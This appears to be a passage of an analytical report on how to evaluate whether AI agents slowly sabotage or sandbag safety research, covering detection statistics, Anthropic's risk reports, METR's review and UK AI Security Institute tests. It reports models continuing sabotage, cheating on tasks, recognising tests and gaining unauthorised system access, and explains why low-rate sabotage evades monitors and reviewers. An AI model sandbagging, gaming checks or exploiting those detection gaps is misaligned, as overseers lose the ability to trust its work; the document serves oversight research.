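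The test with two unpublished papers, which the researchers call a shadow evaluation, is a version of this that uses the human authors' work as the honest run. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. The reviewers had also already spent months on the same questions.

The comparison has weaknesses, which AI as Normal Technology acknowledges. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The sample was two papers. The researchers also had a lot of freedom in interpreting what they saw, and the co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on an early view. When both runs come from AI agents, the evaluator can remove the first two problems by giving both papers to outside experts without saying which is which.

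Two honest runs will sometimes disagree, so one disagreement proves little. Suppose honest runs answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, independently of each other. Two of them will disagree on 32% of questions. A saboteur that always gave the wrong answer would disagree with an honest run on 80%. Over ten questions, flagging an agent with seven or more disagreements would catch that saboteur 88% of the time and flag an honest agent less than 2% of the time.

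A more careful saboteur would be much harder to find. If it gave a deliberately wrong answer to only one question in ten, it would disagree with an honest run on about 37% of questions, compared with 32% for two honest runs. Detecting that difference would take about 1,500 questions, each with a second run, plus as many pairs of honest runs for comparison. The calculation assumes that the two runs make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if the second uses a related model.

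Cost is the main reason not to do this routinely. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. Repeating 100 days of that use would cost $240,000 for one researcher, not counting computing power for the experiments or supervisors' time. Shadow evaluations also take a lot of human work. The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs of two projects.

A company can save money by repeating only a random sample of questions, without telling the agent which ones. If the agent has corrupted its answers to five of 50 questions, repeating five at random gives a 42% chance of including at least one of those. If the two answers to a question differ, the company must still work out which is wrong, which might take a third run.

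The company must also decide where the second run begins. Starting from the agent's latest results takes less work, but the new researcher would inherit any earlier mistakes. The researcher could avoid them by starting from the beginning, but that may mean repeating a year of work.

Repeating the research on the same question can't show whether it was the right question. To test that, the company would have to give the honest researchers only the broad goal, such as making training cheaper, and let them choose their own questions. The two programmes might soon have little in common. Experts would then have to judge which programme had chosen better questions, and they might disagree, since the NeurIPS committees could hardly agree on the best papers even when they read the same ones.

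## What a long-horizon sabotage evaluation can conclude

A long-horizon sabotage evaluation tests whether an AI would or could harm a project through many actions over a long period. If a model passes, its developer may give it more work and check that work less, so the developer needs to know how often a saboteur would pass. The developer can only find out by running the evaluation on cases where someone already knows whether the AI is a saboteur.

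### What it would take to validate one

Validation requires some projects that a model slowly sabotaged and others on which a model worked honestly. An evaluator who doesn't know which is which gives a verdict on each. The detection rate is the share of sabotaged projects that the evaluator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest projects flagged.

Estimating these rates precisely takes many cases. An evaluation that caught only 90% of saboteurs would catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time, so an evaluator who catches 29 out of 29 can be fairly confident that the detection rate is at least 90%. Showing likewise that the false-alarm rate is at most 1% takes 299 honest projects with no false alarms. The rate has to be about that low because most alarms are false when sabotage is rare. If each project lasts six months, these 328 projects add up to 164 years of agent work.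 Showing a detection rate of at least 50% and a false-alarm rate of at most 10% would take only 5 saboteurs and 29 honest projects.

Agents can work in parallel, so a rich company could probably afford the smaller version. It would have more trouble establishing the right answer for each project.

Researchers can create a saboteur by instructing or training a model to do harm, but they then know only what it intended, not whether it succeeded. If the sabotage fails and the evaluator passes the model, the evaluator is wrong about intent but right about harm. Scoring an evaluation of harm therefore requires an estimate of $D$ for every project.

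The labels on the honest cases are uncertain too, because the model that did the work may have the same fault the evaluator is looking for. If the evaluator flags one of these projects, the researchers can't be sure whether the flag is a false alarm or a real finding. A detection rate also applies only to saboteurs like the ones in the test. The three that Anthropic's auditor caught were open about what they were doing, and a model that became a saboteur by accident during training might behave differently.

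Most evaluations last hours, so validation also requires evidence that short tests predict harm in long deployments. Researchers have plenty of short-test scores but almost no measurements of long-run harm to compare them with. They could get some of this evidence by deliberately creating saboteurs of different strengths and checking whether those that sabotage more in short tests also do more damage over six months. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

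### What short tests have found

In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, none of the four models began sabotaging safety research unprompted. When they took over work that another model had started to sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

Starting an evaluation with sabotage already under way avoids one of the labelling problems, since the evaluators only have to judge what the model does next. This setup also resembles a long project, where an agent often takes over from an earlier session.

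However, a 7% continuation rate could lead to very different amounts of sabotage over a long project, depending on what later sessions can see. Suppose one session sabotages some work, and each later session sees only what the session just before it did. The next session has a 7% chance of continuing the sabotage, and the chance that it reaches the session after that is about 0.5%, so it almost always dies out. If 100 later sessions can all see the first session's work instead, and each has a 7% chance of continuing the sabotage, we should expect about seven to do so. Vaid's cheating agents mostly stopped cheating in fresh sessions, which favours the first scenario, but those sessions inherited only notes, not months of code.

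Short scenarios also leave out most of what makes slow sabotage hard to judge. The agent doesn't have to live with its own design decisions, nobody builds on the result, and the scorer looks for single acts of sabotage, not for a slightly lower standard of work. (The problem isn't new. Anthropic's 2024 code-sabotage test covered only a simulated two weeks.)

The models could also tell the institute's scenarios from real use when asked. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand how people monitor them better, than researchers believe. If so, a clean test result would be weaker evidence of how the models behave in real work.

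Even if models behaved the same way in both settings, a rate from short tests would be only one of four quantities that determine the harm in a deployment. A simple model is

$$H = N \times p \times (1 - r) \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of opportunities for sabotage, $p$ is the probability that the model takes one, $r$ is the share of its attempts that reviewers correct in time, and $h$ is the average harm from the rest.

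If a model shows no sabotage in 300 independent scenarios, its true sabotage rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, if it did 10,000 safety-research tasks in a year and reviewers corrected 80% of the sabotage, about 20 acts would remain. Each might waste an hour of work, or one of them might reverse the conclusion of a year-long project.

A company can count $N$ from its logs and estimate $r$ by planting errors for reviewers to find. Estimating $h$ requires knowing how the research would have gone otherwise. For slow degradation, $h$ also varies, because the harm from one shortcut depends on how many others there are.

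### Anthropic's argument about diffuse sandbagging

Without a validated evaluation, a developer has to make its case indirectly, as Anthropic did in its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview. The report covers six ways the model could cause serious harm from inside the company. The first is diffuse sandbagging on safety research, in which the model writes buggy or inefficient code, reports fake data, takes needlessly long over experiments, explores unpromising directions or gives false conclusions, and does so more often than its general ability would predict.

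This definition has the same form as $D$, so it also needs a baseline. One buggy program is not evidence of sandbagging, because honest models write buggy programs too. Anthropic argues that each bad act could be simple, but that a model would have to commit such acts very often to have much effect. To avoid an investigation, it would also have to keep its failure rate close to its rate on other work.

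Anthropic then lists four mitigating factors and rates how much reassurance each one gives.

| Mitigating factor | Strength | Anthropic's main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model probably has no tendency to do this | Moderate | Sandbagging frequent enough to matter would have left signs in the alignment audit or in early use inside the company |
| The company doesn't rely on the model without checks | Moderate | People review its work and validate important results |
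| Monitoring | Weak | A model that sandbagged regularly would probably discuss it in its reasoning often enough for someone to catch it |
| Training on similar tasks | Weak | Training rewards good work on coding and machine-learning tasks that a computer can check, and this probably carries over somewhat to safety research |

Anthropic rates monitoring as weak against diffuse, low-level sandbagging, partly because the behaviour is so simple that a model may not need to reason about it in writing. It rates monitoring as moderate against a different threat, in which the model tampers with a few important experiments. The company would probably need to catch only a small share of those attempts, because one clear case would lead people to look for others. A single case of diffuse sandbagging looks like an ordinary mistake, so catching it doesn't prompt a search for more.

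For projects that are at least one employee's main priority, Anthropic thinks selective sandbagging is unlikely to lead it to a fundamentally wrong conclusion about the whole project. It also thinks sandbagging is unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to implement a specific experiment or safeguard correctly.

This is a judgement by people who know how the company works, not a measurement, and it doesn't cover projects that are nobody's main priority. It also allows a lot of harm. Suppose a programme runs 20 equally long experiments in sequence and would normally finish them in a year. If sandbagging quadruples the time for five of them, the programme takes 21 months, even though no single experiment has gone over the limit.

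### Would researchers notice?

Anthropic's stronger claim is that more harmful sandbagging is more likely to be detected. It accepts that rare, mild sandbagging might go unnoticed, but thinks this would do little to raise the risk of the worst outcomes. It argues that sandbagging frequent and severe enough to raise that risk substantially would very probably be noticed, because researchers pay close attention to the quality of Claude's research.

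This is convincing in extreme cases, because a model that invented data every day would soon be caught and one that wasted an hour a month would hardly matter. The cases in between are harder. Suppose a model takes 25% longer than it needs to on every safety task, and the time similar tasks take typically varies by a factor of two. Nobody would notice the extra time on a single task. By the earlier formula for statistical power, an evaluator would need about 150 tasks from this model and 150 from an honest one to detect the slowdown reliably. Meanwhile, the programme would get only 80% as much done each year.

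Anthropic could reply, perhaps rightly, that losing a fifth of a year's research falls well short of the harm it is worried about, since its example of a very large increase in risk is one that makes a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. But the argument works only if harm becomes noticeable before it becomes large enough to matter, and nobody has measured either threshold.

To notice degraded work, researchers also need an expectation of normal quality, and when a new model arrives, they get it mainly from the previous one. Suppose the old model took three hours to do an analysis and the new one takes one hour, but could have done it in 30 minutes. The researchers see a threefold improvement and have no reason to investigate. After a few months, they expect the analysis to take an hour. This problem was especially likely with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic considered the jump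 in capability from Opus 4.6 larger than those between earlier releases.

The checks will probably weaken. Anthropic expects to rely more on its models as they become more reliable, and says this will undermine the second factor. A model that did poor work everywhere might never earn staff's trust, but one that did ordinary engineering well could earn it for that work. Staff might then extend that trust to safety research, where they have fewer ways to tell whether it is deserved.

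A company could test whether researchers would notice sabotage by simulating its effects. It could ask researchers to join a study in which some projects, chosen at random, use a deliberately weakened model for a few months. The researchers would not know which projects were affected, and would report each month whether they thought theirs was. The company would know how much weaker the model was on standard tasks, so it would learn how often people notice a decline of that size. Repeating the study with smaller reductions would show roughly how small a decline has to be before people stop noticing it.

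### METR's objection

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an earlier form of this argument, which appeared in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates each step of that report separately. On diffuse sandbagging, METR judged the information sufficient but found significant issues with the rigour of the analysis, and it "mostly" agreed that this pathway added little catastrophic risk. For five of the eight pathways, it found no significant issues and agreed outright. METR also agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible.

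The mark was lower mainly because Anthropic's case on this pathway relied on its alignment assessment, a set of tests and reviews of the model's behaviour. METR thought the assessment wasn't sensitive enough to give strong assurance that the model had no tendency to sandbag. METR expected models to recognise artificial scenarios, and it knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

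In METR's tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although the procedures for detecting cheating differed. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR observed that the model often seemed to rationalise incomplete solutions, for example by calling a problem unlikely to affect core functionality. This habit could slowly degrade a project without any plan to do so, and the results would look much like diffuse sandbagging.

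METR also noted, as a minor point, that Anthropic had not said even roughly how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be compatible with dangerous goals. This seems more serious for slow sabotage, because detection and false-alarm rates are undefined until the evaluator says what result would count as an alarm.

METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That track record is much better evidence about sudden harm than about slow harm.

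METR's recommendations included monitoring close to 100% of Claude Code sessions instead of 10%, and setting aside some alignment tests that nobody is allowed to use to improve the model. Anthropic says it improved its monitoring and alignment assessment before the April report. But the first mitigating factor in that report still depends on an alignment audit and early internal use, so METR's main objection applies there too.

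### Why the rating rose in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. The April report rated it as very low but higher than for previous models. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to low.

In a later document on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it became less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, so the change had little to do with slow sabotage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two sets of events. In July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one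 of its tests.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi points out that Anthropic's individual claims still add up to a very low risk, and that the company chose the higher rating because it was less sure of those claims. The new rating therefore isn't evidence that anyone found more sandbagging. But thezvi also asks whether Anthropic would notice a problem, since it found the July incidents only through a large retrospective review. Researchers do, however, use the results of their own projects every day, while many evaluation transcripts may go unread.

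Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also reorganised the argument. For most reversible threats, Anthropic now reasons that a misaligned model would make several attempts, some of them where the company monitors, and that catching one would let the company deal with the rest. This reasoning fits diffuse sandbagging poorly, because no single attempt stands out. For that threat, Anthropic separately claims that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm.

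thezvi agrees that conscious sandbagging would probably come to light over time. Underperformance from something like a lack of motivation worries thezvi more, because it already exists to some extent and seems less likely to be caught. Even so, thezvi doubts that its effects are currently large enough to be a serious problem on their own.

The separate claim covers only faults that Anthropic already knows about and faults that appear in particular contexts. Anthropic makes two other claims about a model that secretly and deliberately does poor work across a wide range of situations. It considers such a model very unlikely to exist, but only "somewhat likely" to be stopped before it did catastrophic harm. Both the separate claim and the claim that such a model is unlikely depend on the view that current models are bad at hiding what they do, so a model that had slowly sabotaged work without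 being detected would be evidence against much of the argument.

The definition of harm has also narrowed since February. The February threat model included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the April one excludes "honest mistakes", and thezvi describes the same exclusion in August. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to assess misalignment, but it means that if one model set back safety research by six months deliberately and another did so by mistake, only the first would count towards the rating. To apply the rule to a slow decline, someone would have to know the model's intent.

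Outside reviewers have had limited means of checking any of this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's review of the August argument, relies only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although the company made no redactions.

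### Claims that do not depend on knowing the truth about the agent

A developer can still limit how much harm a slow saboteur could have done. These limits hold whatever the agent intended, so they don't require an honest model for comparison.

Suppose a company has 500 regression tests that the agent can't change. If all 500 pass after a year, the behaviours they check still work on the tested inputs, whoever wrote the code. Passing doesn't rule out other kinds of damage, such as code debt.

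If an independent team repeats 30 randomly chosen results from the agent's research and all of them hold up, the company can be about 95% confident that no more than 10% of the agent's results would fail replication. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 replications, all successful. The limit covers research directions the agent abandoned only if the sample includes them, and it holds only if the other team doesn't rely on a model related to the agent's.

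Human review limits harm only to the extent that reviewers catch problems. The company can measure how often they do by planting errors. If reviewers find 24 of 30, their detection rate $r$ is about 80% for errors of that kind, but it may be much lower for other kinds. Auditors with full records did little better than chance at recognising sabotaged safety research, so a company shouldn't assume that a person's approval is strong evidence against sabotage.

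A paired comparison puts an upper limit on the overall decline, but that limit depends on the baseline. Suppose an evaluator estimates that an agent's work made later tasks take 2% longer than an honest model's would have, with a 95% interval from 2% shorter to 6% longer. The evaluator can conclude that the agent probably added no more than about 6%, but can't rule out sabotage, because the agent might have deliberately added 3%.

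| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model does not start sabotage in short tests | Realistic scenarios with opportunities for sabotage | The UK AI Security Institute found none in four models, but they could tell the tests from real use |
| An audit would catch open sabotage | Known saboteurs and honest models | Anthropic's auditor correctly identified three saboteurs and two benign models |
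| An audit would catch slow sabotage | Many long projects with known intent and known harm | No published test |
| Researchers would notice harm large enough to matter | A blind test with declines of known size | Anthropic's judgement and experience, but no published test |
| Damage of a particular kind stayed below a stated limit | Preserved tests, random replications or reviews with planted errors | A company can collect this now |
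| No slow sabotage occurred | A reliable counterfactual, and proof of intent for even very small declines | None |
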